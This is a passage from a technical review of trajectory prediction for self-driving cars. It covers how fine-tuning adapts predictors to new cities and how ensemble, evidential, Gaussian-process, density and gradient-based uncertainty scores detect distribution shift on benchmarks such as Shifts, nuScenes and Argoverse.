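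The average error over five seconds fell by 71% to 5.0 m, and the average error over the first second fell by 79% to 0.87 m, so the unadapted network was about 4 m off within the first second. Assuming that a car keeps its current speed would rarely give so large an error, so the network must have failed at something basic, such as a difference in typical speeds or in how the two datasets record positions. Adapting to data from a few hundred vehicles can evidently fix such a gross mismatch. An error of 5 m is still large, though, and the result doesn't show that a network can learn local driving habits from so few examples.

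*STEP* (2025) provides better evidence for fine-tuning on small amounts of data. Several predictors trained on Argoverse 2 did badly on rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts. After fine-tuning on a small part of rounD, they did about as well as predictors trained on rounD from scratch, and sometimes better, with far less computing. Fine-tuning also changed the ranking. ADAPT generally did best without any roundabout data, but Wayformer tended to do best once it had some. A company that plans to fine-tune should therefore compare predictors after fine-tuning.

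Without adaptation, a neural network may not be worth using. In *CAMNet* (2025), networks trained on Argoverse 2 did worse than a constant-velocity formula on tracks assembled from the position messages that some cars broadcast to one another. After fine-tuning, CAMNet's own network beat the formula, but its errors remained much larger than on Argoverse 2. The messages have gaps and cover few of the vehicles present, and retraining can't fix either problem.

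### What fine-tuning loses

Park and colleagues did not retest their Korean models on American data, so nobody knows how much worse those models became on it. The decline can be considerable, as it was when Feng and colleagues fine-tuned AutoBot.

Retraining only the decoder doesn't prevent forgetting, because the new decoder replaces the old one. But a company can easily avoid this by keeping one shared encoder and a separate decoder for each city, and loading the decoder for the city the car is in. Forecasts for the American cities would then be exactly as good as before. This wouldn't help with an unusual junction in a familiar city, since the car would still load that city's decoder.

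Forgetting matters more if the predictor keeps learning on the road, which Park and colleagues suggest as a next step. The car can collect the necessary labels itself by observing what happens in the few seconds after each forecast, but the updated model is hard to check. A fine-tuned model can be fully tested before anyone drives with it, while a model that updates itself during a drive has changed since it was tested. A week of quiet traffic could make it worse at rare manoeuvres it once handled well. It is safer to collect recordings on the road, retrain the model elsewhere, and test the new version on both old and new cities before release.

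## Whether ensemble and Bayesian uncertainty rises under shift

Until a company has recordings from a new city to retrain on, a rise in the predictor's uncertainty could warn it that forecasts there are less reliable. The largest test of this, on the Shifts data, found almost no rise, but smaller tests on other data found clear increases.

### City and weather in the Shifts benchmark

Malinin and colleagues trained their predictors on 388,406 scenes from Moscow, all without rain, sleet or snow. They tested them on 26,865 other dry Moscow scenes and on 9,939 shifted scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, in any weather. A separate development set has shifted scenes from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin. The tracking method is the same and traffic drives on the right in all six places, so in those respects the shift is milder than moving from one public dataset to another.

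The benchmark's single "shifted" label mixes city and weather, but at least 79% of the shifted test scenes were dry, which limits how much the weather can matter. The full test data include 5,726 scenes with precipitation. Moscow must account for 3,669 of these, because the familiar test set leaves out that many Moscow scenes. That leaves 2,057 for the other five places combined.

Both baseline predictors learn to imitate recorded driving one time step at a time. The behavioural-cloning model uses a simple recurrent network, and the deep imitative model has a more flexible decoder.

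| Predictor | Models in ensemble | minADE, Moscow | minADE, shifted | Change | AUROC for shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 0.829 m | 1.084 m | +31% | 52.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 5 | 0.777 m | 1.014 m | +31% | 52.1% |
| Deep imitative model | 1 | 0.759 m | 0.942 m | +24% | 51.8% |
| Deep imitative model | 5 | 0.728 m | 0.918 m | +26% | 50.9% |

Forecast errors were a quarter to a third higher in the new cities, but the uncertainty scores hardly separated those cities from Moscow. An ensemble of five models forecast better than a single model but was no better at detecting the shift. On the development set, an ensemble of five behavioural-cloning models scored 49.2% at detecting the shift, slightly worse than chance.

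Precipitation is unlikely to explain most of the rise in error. If the single behavioural-cloning model did as well on dry shifted scenes as in Moscow, its average error on the wet and snowy ones would have to be about 2.1 m, two and a half times the Moscow figure. Testing it on the 3,669 unused Moscow scenes would measure the effect of weather directly, and the benchmark includes software for splitting the data differently. Some of the rise may also come from harder traffic in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, which can't be ruled out without a locally trained model for comparison.

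### How the baselines turn several models into one score

A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks. Dropout, an alternative that takes less compute, switches off a random part of one network at each pass, so repeated passes give different forecasts. Both methods approximate a Bayesian calculation that would average the forecasts of all possible network settings, weighting each setting by how plausible it is given the training data.

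The Shifts baselines adapt Robust Imitative Planning, which *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) introduced for choosing a car's own path. With five models, the adapted version works as follows.

1. Each model generates ten paths, which makes 50.
2. Every model calculates the log-probability of every path, which makes 250 values.
3. The method averages the five values for each path and keeps the five paths with the highest averages.
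4. The uncertainty score is minus the mean of those five averages.
5. A separate rescaling turns the averages into path probabilities that add up to one.

The uncertainty score has to use the values from before the rescaling. Afterwards the mean of five probabilities would be 0.2 in every scene.

With a single model, this score mainly measures how widely the model spreads its forecasts. A parked car gets a narrow forecast and a low score, while a car approaching a junction gets a wide forecast and a high one. Most of that difference is aleatoric. With more models, the score also reflects some of the disagreement between them, because a path that one model generates and the others rate as unlikely gets a low average. But such a path tends to drop out of the top five, so the third step discards part of the disagreement that the ensemble was meant to measure.

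Malinin and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, so that disagreement between models lowers the value. If two models give a path log-probabilities of −10 and −14, the ordinary average is −12 and the stricter value is −14. This didn't help. With five models, the AUROC was 51.4% for behavioural cloning and 51.2% for the deep imitative model. The best result, from five behavioural-cloning models with dropout and the stricter value, was only 54.5%.

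### The benchmark's other tasks

The temperature task gave much better results, as seen in the comparison of disagreement with total variance. Results were similar for a related task in the same benchmark, predicting the type of precipitation. Malinin and colleagues trained ten decision-tree models on tropical, dry and mild climates between September and April, and tested them on snowy and polar climates between May and July. Accuracy fell from 68% to 47%. Measures of epistemic uncertainty detected the shift with an AUROC of 83% to 84%, against 66% to 67% for measures of total uncertainty. Across both weather tasks, every epistemic measure had an AUROC of at least 78% on the final test data.

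The benchmark's translation task suggests that the wrong kind of score may not be the only reason the motion baselines failed. The translation models learned mostly from news and parliamentary text, and the shifted data were Reddit posts full of slang and spelling mistakes. Their uncertainty score, the negative log-likelihood averaged over five candidate translations, was very similar in form to the motion score. Yet it reached 80.1% with three models and 79.2% with one.

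A score based on total uncertainty can therefore detect a shift that makes the outputs themselves less certain, as slang does with a translation model. Although predictors trained in Moscow made larger errors in Tel Aviv, their outputs evidently did not become much less certain. Malinin and colleagues suggest that this may be because aleatoric uncertainty is high in all the traffic data.

### Separating disagreement from total entropy

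Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes y with probabilities p(y), it is

H(p) = −Σ_y p(y) ln p(y)

Suppose that an ensemble has M models, that model m predicts the distribution pₘ, and that p̄ is the average of the M distributions. The total uncertainty is H(p̄). Because p̄ is an average, we can write it as

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σ_y pₘ(y) ln p̄(y)

Replacing ln p̄(y) with ln pₘ(y) − ln[pₘ(y)/p̄(y)] splits this into two parts:

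H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ D(pₘ‖p̄)

The first part is the expected entropy, which is the average entropy of the individual models' forecasts and serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the average KL divergence of the models' forecasts from their mean forecast. It equals the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model, and it serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when all the models predict the same distribution and positive otherwise.

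Take two models that each give probabilities for a car going straight or turning left.

| Situation | Model A | Model B | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models unsure | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Confident models that disagree | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Confident models that agree | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

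The top two rows have the same total uncertainty, but only the second suggests a lack of relevant training data. Mutual information distinguishes the two. Like variance, it doesn't detect mistakes that the models share, so the bottom row would look the same even if every car at that junction turned left.

Mutual information also cannot exceed ln M, which is 0.69 for two models and 1.10 for three. In the earlier construction-site example, the forecasts of 20 m and 40 m barely overlap, so the value is already close to 0.69. It would not rise noticeably if the forecasts were 200 m apart, whereas the variance would grow a hundredfold. This limit hardly matters for detecting shift, but it makes mutual information a poor measure of how many metres apart the models' forecasts are.

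### Artificial corruptions on nuScenes

In *Stochasticity in Motion*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024) applied this split to modern predictors, which forecast continuous positions instead of a short list of manoeuvres. They fitted a mixture of bell curves to the endpoints that each model predicted, drew random samples from each mixture, and estimated the entropies by averaging the negative log density over the samples.

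Their ensembles have three members. For the detection test, they combined three different networks, LAformer, PGP and LaPred, trained on nuScenes. They corrupted the test data in four ways:

- reversing the target vehicle's past track
- shuffling the positions in that track
- setting half of every vehicle's history to zero
- deleting three quarters of the lanes

Epistemic uncertainty rose under every corruption. For three of the corruptions, median epistemic uncertainty was above the upper quartile for the original data. With half the histories set to zero, it was above the original median but not the upper quartile, perhaps because vehicles that have just come into view also have short histories in ordinary data. Aleatoric uncertainty rose too, but Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty identifies the corrupted scenes most reliably.

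They give no AUROC. If the original and corrupted scores formed bell curves of equal width, a corrupted median at the upper quartile of the original scores would correspond to an AUROC of 68%. So the result is well above what the Shifts baselines achieved, but it doesn't by itself show that a car could recognise individual corrupted scenes with few false alarms.

It is also weak evidence about new cities. No real car produces a track whose positions come in random order, so training doesn't push the networks to handle such an input in the same way. In Ann Arbor, the tracks are smooth and the lanes join up, as they do in Moscow. The corruptions are closer to failures of the tracker or map, and the evidence that uncertainty can detect those failures is encouraging.

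The experiment still does not show whether a better score would have worked on Shifts. Malinin and colleagues used mutual information for weather prediction but not for motion prediction. Their motion ensembles also combined networks of the same design, which are more likely to share mistakes than three networks of different designs.

### Ensembles at six intersections

Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied real changes of place in *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, using recordings from one intersection in China, four in the United States and one in Bulgaria. Drones recorded the traffic everywhere except in Bulgaria, where traffic cameras did. For each intersection, they trained an ensemble of five copies of a network called GRIP++ to forecast three seconds of motion from the previous three, then tested each ensemble on all six intersections.

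Each copy of GRIP++ outputs just one path, so differences between the five paths are the only source of uncertainty. At each time step, Shao and colleagues treat the five predicted positions as samples from a bell curve with standard deviations σₓ and σ_y, and calculate its entropy:

H = 1 + ln 2π + ln(σₓσ_y)

They then average over the time steps. The entropy is 1.45 if the predictions scatter by 0.5 m in each direction and 2.84 if they scatter by 1 m.

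On the Chinese intersection, the local ensemble had an average error of 0.389 m. Single models trained elsewhere did 95% to 265% worse than the local single model. The worst ensemble trained elsewhere did 221% worse than the local ensemble, so averaging five models helped but did not solve the problem. Shao and colleagues report that when a change of intersection made forecasts worse, the entropy also rose. This is the most direct evidence here that ensemble disagreement increases in a new place.

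However, their matrix contains averages over whole datasets, and an average can rise clearly while the individual scores still overlap. If the average rose by half a standard deviation, the AUROC would be only about 64%.

Within the Chinese data, the target's current speed had the strongest influence on the entropy, while the number and closeness of surrounding road users had little. If five models disagree slightly about a car's speed, their predicted positions will be more spread out for a fast car than for a slow one. Traffic at two of the American intersections was faster than in China, so the entropy there would probably have been somewhat higher even in familiar conditions.

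Comparing ensembles from different intersections on the same test scenes would remove the effect of speed. But a car on the road has only one ensemble, so it has to compare that ensemble's scores in the new place with its scores at home. An alarm based on raw entropy might go off on any fast road.

The study's results also favor separately trained models over dropout. On the Chinese intersection, dropout raised the average error to 0.477 m, compared with 0.40 to 0.41 m for the single models and 0.389 m for the ensemble. Dropout's uncertainty scores were also worse. Shao and colleagues think dropout may have reduced accuracy because it required a change to the training objective.

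### Evidential networks

Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one. An evidential network estimates both kinds of uncertainty in one pass by predicting the amount of evidence for each outcome as well as the probabilities. For example, evidence counts of 600 for going straight and 300 for turning left give probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, while counts of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities with far less evidence.

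Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, built such a network from CoverNet, a predictor that chooses among a fixed set of possible paths, here 64. For path c, the count is

α_c = 1 + N_c · r(z | c)

where N_c is the number of training examples that followed that path, z is a short numerical description of the scene, and r is the density of similar descriptions among those examples. In a scene unlike any in training, r is close to zero for every path. All the counts then fall to one and the total falls to 64, which signals the greatest possible epistemic uncertainty.

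The full version calculates separate counts from the target's past motion, the map and the surrounding traffic, then averages them. An engineer can use the separate counts to check which part of the scene looked unfamiliar. In one example, the map count was much lower at a roundabout, a road type missing from the training data, than on an ordinary two-lane road.

They tested two shifts on nuScenes. In the first, the training scenes came from Singapore and excluded roundabouts and scenes described as having a big street, while the shifted scenes came from Boston and had descriptions that mention a roundabout. In the second, the training data contained only vehicles that had travelled less than 10 m in the past second, and the shifted data contained faster ones. The table gives the AUROC for detecting each shift.

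| Uncertainty score | New city with roundabouts | Faster vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, highest path probability | 78.6% | 21.8% |
| Ten models, highest path probability | 77.7% | 24.0% |
| Five models, variance of the probability | 55.2% | 69.3% |
| Ten models, variance of the probability | 55.3% | 91.3% |
| Evidential, one description of the scene | 75.6% | 91.9% |
| Evidential, separate motion, map and traffic | 83.8% | 95.5% |

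Itkina and Kochenderfer emphasise that their network beats ensembles, and it leads in both columns. In the city test, though, the gap is mostly due to how they scored the ensembles' epistemic uncertainty. The same five models reached 78.6% in detecting the change when the score was the highest path probability, which Itkina and Kochenderfer classify as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

The variance of a probability is an awkward measure of disagreement between models when there are 64 paths to choose from. If two models give a path probabilities of 0.02 and 0.06, the second is three times the first, yet the variance is only 0.0004. Probabilities of 0.80 and 0.90 are much closer in relative terms, but their variance is 0.0025. So if an unfamiliar city makes all the probabilities smaller, the variance can fall even as the models' relative disagreement grows. This may be why variance did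 so badly there.

Unlike variance, the highest probability failed on faster vehicles. Its AUROC was far below 50%, so the ensembles were usually more confident about the unfamiliar vehicles than the familiar ones. Reversing the score would have given 76% to 78%, but nobody could know in advance that it needed reversing. Since the highest probability worked for one shift and variance for the other, success on a single shift is weak evidence that a score will work on others.

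The evidential network is the only one in the table to exceed 80% on both, but its predictions were somewhat less accurate than the ensembles'. In the city test, its most likely path ended 10.5 m from the true endpoint on familiar data, compared with 9.3 m for the ensembles and 10.6 m for CoverNet alone. Itkina and Kochenderfer note that the part that estimates densities can be brittle and slow to train.

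The shift behind the 83.8% score includes a change of driving side and a selection of scenes that favours a type of junction absent from training, as well as the change of city. But some Boston scenes whose descriptions mention a roundabout also contain ordinary straight roads, so part of the shifted data may have been fairly familiar. Cleaner labels might have given a higher score.

### The Gaussian process method called SHIFT

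*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SHIFT, which is unrelated to the Shifts dataset. SHIFT also starts from CoverNet but replaces its last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty depends on how similar an input is to the training examples.

For this to work, the earlier layers must not squeeze unfamiliar scenes together with familiar ones. Spectral normalisation helps to prevent this by limiting how strongly each layer can stretch its input. The last layer then represents a scene by a list of features Φ, and its uncertainty about the weight on those features has the inverse covariance

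Σ⁻¹ ≈ I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over the training examples, I is the identity matrix and pᵢ is the predicted probability. With a single feature equal to 1 and probabilities of 0.5, 400 relevant examples reduce the variance from 1 to 1/(1 + 400 × 0.25), or about 0.01. If no training example has that feature, the variance stays at 1. A second component estimates noise that varies with the scene, to keep aleatoric uncertainty separate.

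Manas and colleagues also teach the network which paths obey traffic rules before training it on recorded driving. A language model writes short programs that check, for example, whether a path stays on the road or runs a red light, and a person reviews them. What the network learns from the rules then constrains its training on recorded driving.

They tested the method in both directions between the two nuScenes cities. The rank in the table is the average position of the true path when the network's 415 candidate paths are ordered from most to least probable, so lower is better.

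| Test city | Training city | minADE, five paths | Negative log-likelihood | Rank of true path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 2.14 m | 3.19 | 12.2 |
| Boston | Singapore | 2.50 m | 3.54 | 17.6 |
| Singapore | Singapore | 2.16 m | 3.23 | 12.5 |
| Singapore | Boston | 2.41 m | 3.47 | 16.6 |

Training in the other city instead of locally raised minADE by 17% in Boston and 12% in Singapore. For a simpler Gaussian process without the rules or the noise component, the increases were 22% and 18%. So the method made the predictor more robust, but accuracy still fell.

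The likelihoods are harder to interpret as evidence about uncertainty. In Boston, the change from 3.19 to 3.54 means the typical probability of the true path fell by about 30%. This could happen because the network became appropriately less confident or because it assigned high probability to the wrong paths. Expected calibration error is the usual way to distinguish these cases. It compares predicted probabilities with how often the predictions come true. If paths with a probability of 0.3 are right 20% of the time, the gap for that group is 0.1.

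Manas and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.02 on the standard nuScenes split, against 0.05 for the original CoverNet, but both cities appear in that split's training and test data. The model's design gives good reason to expect its epistemic variance to rise in unfamiliar scenes. For the transfers between cities, however, they report accuracy and likelihood, not calibration error or how well the variance detects the new city.

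Itkina and Kochenderfer measured calibration after a change of city. CoverNet's calibration error rose from 0.056 on its Singapore data to 0.200 on the Boston roundabout scenes, while that of a ten-model ensemble stayed near 0.09. An ensemble's confidence can evidently fall roughly in line with its accuracy in a new city, even when the variance between its models is useless for detecting the change.

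The Gaussian process also runs quickly, taking 7.4 milliseconds per forecast compared with 5.6 for CoverNet. It would therefore suit a moving car better than a large ensemble if later tests showed that its variance is as informative as the ensemble's.

### Why the results differ

Ordinary variation between scenes can hide a rise in epistemic uncertainty. For example, a home city might have ten equally common kinds of scene, with aleatoric uncertainties of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. A new city has the same mix, but the models' lack of local data adds 0.5 of epistemic uncertainty to each scene. The new city's scene then has the higher total uncertainty in 55 of the 100 possible pairs of a new scene and a home scene, so the AUROC is only 55%. Removing the aleatoric part exactly would raise it to 100% with the same ensemble.

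The Shifts data are consistent with this explanation. Across the test data, more vehicles are labeled "stationary" than "moving forward". A parked car in Tel Aviv should get a low uncertainty score and a car approaching a junction in Moscow a high one, whatever the ensemble has learned about each city. An AUROC of 52.8% corresponds to two normal distributions whose means are only a tenth of a standard deviation apart.

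But this can be the whole explanation only if the disagreement did rise, and nobody has shown that it did for these baselines. Subtracting the standard deviation between models gave no improvement, though the resulting score still depended mainly on the average log-probability. A better test would be to calculate mutual information for the same ensembles, which should not require retraining because the models already provide probability densities. If the AUROC stayed near 50%, models trained on the same Moscow recordings probably agree with one another in the new cities even where they are wrong. Wiederer and colleagues later used the Shifts data with a detector separate from the forecast.

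The size and type of the shift also matter. Malinin and colleagues counted every scene from the new cities as shifted, including easy ones, and errors rose by about a third at most. Itkina and Kochenderfer chose scenes with an unfamiliar kind of junction in a country that drives on the opposite side. At the six intersections, errors on the Chinese data nearly doubled or more for single models trained elsewhere. Uncertainty unsurprisingly responds more to such large changes, but a company expanding from one right-hand-traffic city to another is closer to the situation in Shifts.

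The amount of training data may also help explain the contrast. Only about 39% of the 1,000 nuScenes scenes come from Singapore, while the Shifts baselines were trained on more than 388,000 Moscow scenes. With so much data, a predictor will have had examples resembling most ordinary streets, so its models are less likely to disagree in another city, even though local habits can still make its forecasts worse there. The high detection scores on small datasets may therefore overstate how well detection would work with the much larger predictors that companies use.

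## Detecting shift from a predictor's internal features and gradients

A predictor outputs only a few paths and their probabilities for each scene, so a scene can be unusual in ways that hardly change the output. Those differences might still affect the network's internal values. Two detectors that use these values have been tested on the Shifts data, with the same cities and labels on which the ensembles scored close to chance.

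### Fitting a density to the encoder's features

Wiederer and colleagues built their detector on an adapted version of the predictor HiVT. The predictor's encoder turns each road user's track, together with the lanes and traffic within 50 m, into 128 numbers called features.

1. Train the predictor on the dry Moscow scenes.
2. Freeze it, so that nothing added later can change its forecasts.
3. Run the training scenes through the encoder and fit a Gaussian mixture, here a weighted sum of six bell curves, to the features.
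4. For a new scene, calculate the features and look up how dense the training features are at that point.

The score is the negative log-likelihood of the features h:

score(h) = −ln Σ_c φ_c N(h; m_c, S_c)

where φ_c is the weight of bell curve c, m_c its centre and S_c its covariance, which describes how far it stretches in each direction. A high score means that few training scenes had similar features.

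A single bell curve can be a poor fit even for one feature. Suppose half the training scenes have values near 0 and half have values near 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single bell curve fitted to all of them peaks at 5, where there are no training scenes. A mixture of two bell curves gives a score of 1.6 at 0 or 10 and 13.4 at 5, and the higher score correctly marks 5 as unusual.

The mixture adds only 0.05 milliseconds per forecast, much less than an ensemble would. Wiederer and colleagues compared the mixture with four other scores from the same predictor.

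| Score | AUROC for shift |
|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood under the predicted paths | 50.3% |
| Error estimated by a separate small network | 52.3% |
| Variance of a Gaussian process on the features | 52.6% |
| Average confidence in the paths | 54.6% |
| Latent Gaussian mixture | 56.8% |

The mixture did best, but it was still a weak detector. Retraining the predictor with every spread fixed at 1 m and fitting a new mixture to its features raised the AUROC to 59.3%. That gain was slightly larger than the gain from switching from average confidence to the mixture, so the ranking of the better scores might not hold for another predictor.

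Fitting the mixture requires no shifted data, but Wiederer and colleagues used some to choose the number of bell curves. They tried eight values and kept the one with the highest AUROC on the development set, which includes shifted scenes. Those scenes come from different cities than the shifted test scenes, so using them probably gave the detector only a small advantage.

The AUROC is probably low partly because the encoder learned to keep what helps with forecasting in Moscow. If some aspect of a Tel Aviv street never mattered in Moscow, the encoder may ignore it and produce features that look ordinary. The mixture also gives high scores to rare Moscow scenes, which count as false alarms.

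### Forecasting the second half of the past

*Forecasting the Past*, published by De Vita and colleagues in April 2026, uses the same pretrained predictor but adds a second task, forecasting the most recent part of what the car has already recorded. The car can check this forecast while driving, but it can't compute the usual forecasting loss because the future hasn't happened yet.

In Shifts, each track has 25 past positions. De Vita and colleagues split them into the first 12 and the last 13, and stretch both halves to 25 positions by interpolation to fit the network's input and output sizes. The frozen encoder processes the first half and the map. A new decoder, with the same design as the original one, learns to predict the second half from the encoder's output. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood:

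L_past = −ln p(second half | first half, map)

To score a new scene, they calculate how steeply this loss changes with h_L, the numbers that enter the decoder's last layer:

S = ‖∇_{h_L} L_past‖₂

The gradient ∇ lists how much the loss would change for a small change in each of those numbers, and the bars denote its length as a vector. A large S means a small adjustment inside the network would greatly improve or worsen the fit to what the vehicle did. Computing S doesn't update the network or require the vehicle's future motion.

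This gradient score reached an AUROC of 71.0% on Shifts, 14 points above the latent Gaussian mixture, and was stable across repeated runs. The raw loss of the same decoder reached only 51.0%, so almost all of the improvement comes from taking the gradient.

### Why the gradient might work better than the loss

De Vita and colleagues argue that the gradient combines information about the loss with information about the network's internal state. The mathematics of a single bell curve suggests a more specific reason. If the decoder predicts a position μ with spread σ, and the vehicle was at y, then

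L = (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ln σ + constant

and the size of the gradient with respect to μ is |y − μ|/σ². Two forecasts can have the same loss and very different gradients.

| Predicted spread | Distance from the true position | Loss, without the constant | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 m | 0.49 m | 0.5 | 7.8 |

The wide forecast was off by one standard deviation, which is ordinary. The narrow one was off by about two, which is more surprising, but its loss is no higher because the ln σ term lowers the loss for narrow forecasts. The loss therefore depends on both how surprising the motion was and how predictable the scene is, so differences in predictability between scenes can hide surprising motion. The gradient gives much more weight to forecasts that were confident and wrong.

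This explanation is only partial, because the full score also includes the gradients for the spreads and path probabilities. But it is consistent with De Vita and colleagues' comparison with two autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a track. One receives the whole track, and the other receives a track with half the positions hidden. The table shows AUROC on Shifts.

| Network | Raw loss | Gradient at last layer | Gradient at encoder output | Gradient for all parameters |
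|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 50.0% | 50.6% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| Masked autoencoder | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| Forecasting the past | 51.0% | 71.3% | 60.2% | 58.7% |

The autoencoders use squared error and predict no spread. If their last layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the gradient of the loss with respect to that input is −2Wᵀ(y − ŷ), where y is the target and ŷ is the reconstruction. The gradient's length depends mostly on the size of the error, so it should rank scenes much as the loss does, and in the table it does hardly better than the loss. Forecasting also differs from reconstruction in other ways, so training the forecasting decoder with squared error would show how much the predicted spread matters.

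The gradient may not be necessary either. In the bell-curve example, one can calculate |y − μ|/σ² directly from the decoder's output. De Vita and colleagues didn't test such a score, but research on image classifiers suggests it is worth trying. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced GradNorm, a gradient score that detected unfamiliar images better than the methods it was compared with. At the last layer, GradNorm is the size of the features multiplied by a measure of how uneven the predicted probabilities are. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) tested that measure alone and found an average AUROC of 93.5% over six pairs of small image datasets, against 90.6% for GradNorm. The difference is small compared with the variation between pairs, but the result shows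 that the gradient wasn't needed there.

Whether unfamiliar inputs produce larger or smaller gradients also depends on the loss. GradNorm produces smaller gradients for unfamiliar inputs, although De Vita and colleagues cite it as evidence of the opposite. GradNorm's loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from being equal, and classifiers are usually more confident about familiar images. When Huang and colleagues used the predicted class as the target instead, unfamiliar images did produce larger gradients. *Forecasting the Past* uses the vehicle's actual motion as the target, so its gradients should be larger in unfamiliar scenes, as they were on Shifts.

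The gap between layers is large, so it matters how De Vita and colleagues chose the last one. If they chose it by comparing test results, 71% is somewhat optimistic. However, Huang and colleagues had already found that the last layer worked best for images, so there was a reason to choose it in advance.

### Withheld turns and speeds on Argoverse

To study a change in behaviour, De Vita and colleagues removed certain kinds of track from the first Argoverse dataset, trained a separate HiVT predictor on each reduced set, and tried to detect the removed kind. They compared their score with three standard methods for finding outliers among the encoder's features, but not with the latent Gaussian mixture.

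| Removed from training | Gradient score | Best of the three other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Left turns | 70.3% | 55.2% |
| Tracks with a top speed above the median | 79.2% | 70.8% |

These results are less convincing than they look. De Vita and colleagues report that the removed tracks often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of the pattern on Shifts, and that results varied more between runs. If the removed tracks usually had smaller gradients, a score that treats large gradients as suspicious would have an AUROC below 50%. They don't explain how this fits with the AUROCs above 70%. If they reversed the score for Argoverse, a company couldn't rely on it for an unknown shift, because it wouldn't know whether large or small gradients indicated that shift.

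They suspect that training went badly because so many tracks were missing. Under the paper's cut-offs, each turn test removed nearly straight tracks as well as turns in one direction, so the predictors would have trained without most ordinary driving. A company would be unlikely to end up with such a strange training set by accident.

The speed test is also easier than it sounds, because a vehicle's past track shows its speed. Comparing the vehicle's highest observed speed with the median needs no neural network and would probably detect the removed tracks better than 79.2%. The test does show that the gradient contains some information about speed.

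### What an AUROC of 71% means in use

A car needs a threshold above which it treats a scene as unfamiliar. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would cause far too many false alarms. Neither Wiederer and colleagues nor De Vita and colleagues report what share of shifted scenes they detect at a fixed false-alarm rate, but that share can be roughly estimated with a simple assumption.

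Suppose that familiar and shifted scores both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and that their means are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. For an AUROC of 71%, d is 0.78. A threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the familiar mean gives false alarms on 5% of familiar scenes and detects 1 − Φ(1.645 − 0.78) = 19% of shifted ones. The table is an illustration based on this assumption, not a measurement.

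| Score | AUROC | Detected with 5% false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms | False alarms needed to detect 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% | 5% | 1% | 80% |
| Latent Gaussian mixture | 56.8% | 8% | 2% | 73% |
| Mixture, fixed spread | 59.3% | 9% | 2% | 69% |
| Gradient score | 71.0% | 19% | 6% | 52% |

The gradient score would therefore miss four out of five shifted scenes at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is already high for a car. At one score per second, that rate would produce three false alarms a minute in the home city.

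The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common shifted scenes are. They make up 27% of the Shifts test data, so about 59% of alarms from the gradient score would be correct there. If only 1% of scenes were shifted, 10,000 scenes would produce 19 correct alarms and 495 false ones. A single score is therefore a poor reason to brake, but pooling scores over a whole drive could detect shift much more reliably.

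Real scores may not follow these curves. Suppose instead that 42% of the shifted scenes are unfamiliar and score above every Moscow scene, while the other 58% look just like Moscow scenes. The AUROC is still 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 71%, but at a 5% false-alarm rate the detector now catches 45% of shifted scenes, including all the unfamiliar ones, which are the only ones worth catching. This case may be too optimistic, but it shows why a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate would be more informative than AUROC alone.

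### City, weather or sensors

Both detectors have only one result for all shifted test scenes, so the effects of city and weather can't be separated. De Vita and colleagues nonetheless write that their score captures both new cities and new weather.

At most 21% of the shifted test scenes had precipitation. A detector that ranked all of these above every familiar scene, but did no better than chance on the dry shifted scenes, would have an AUROC of 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.5, or about 60%. Precipitation alone could therefore explain both results of the latent Gaussian mixture, though only if it were very easy to detect. It can't fully explain the gradient score's 71%, which requires an AUROC of at least 63% on the dry scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor even if the score detects precipitation perfectly.

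So the gradient score responds to something about the new cities besides precipitation, but not necessarily to their roads or drivers. The recordings from those cities may also differ from Moscow's in season, time of day or share of parked vehicles. The score is probably also sensitive to tracking noise. If a parked car has a predicted spread of 5 cm and its tracked position jumps by 10 cm, the gradient in the bell-curve example is 0.1/0.05² = 40, compared with 1 for the one-metre miss. Slightly noisier tracking could therefore raise the score a lot even if the traffic were the same.

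An alarm about rough tracks could be useful to a company, since rough tracks can also spoil forecasts. But the company would need to know the cause, because new recordings from the city won't help if a sensor is badly calibrated. Neither paper tests a change of sensors. Their controls compare methods instead. Wiederer and colleagues kept the predictor fixed and changed the score, while De Vita and colleagues reused that predictor and varied the loss and layer.

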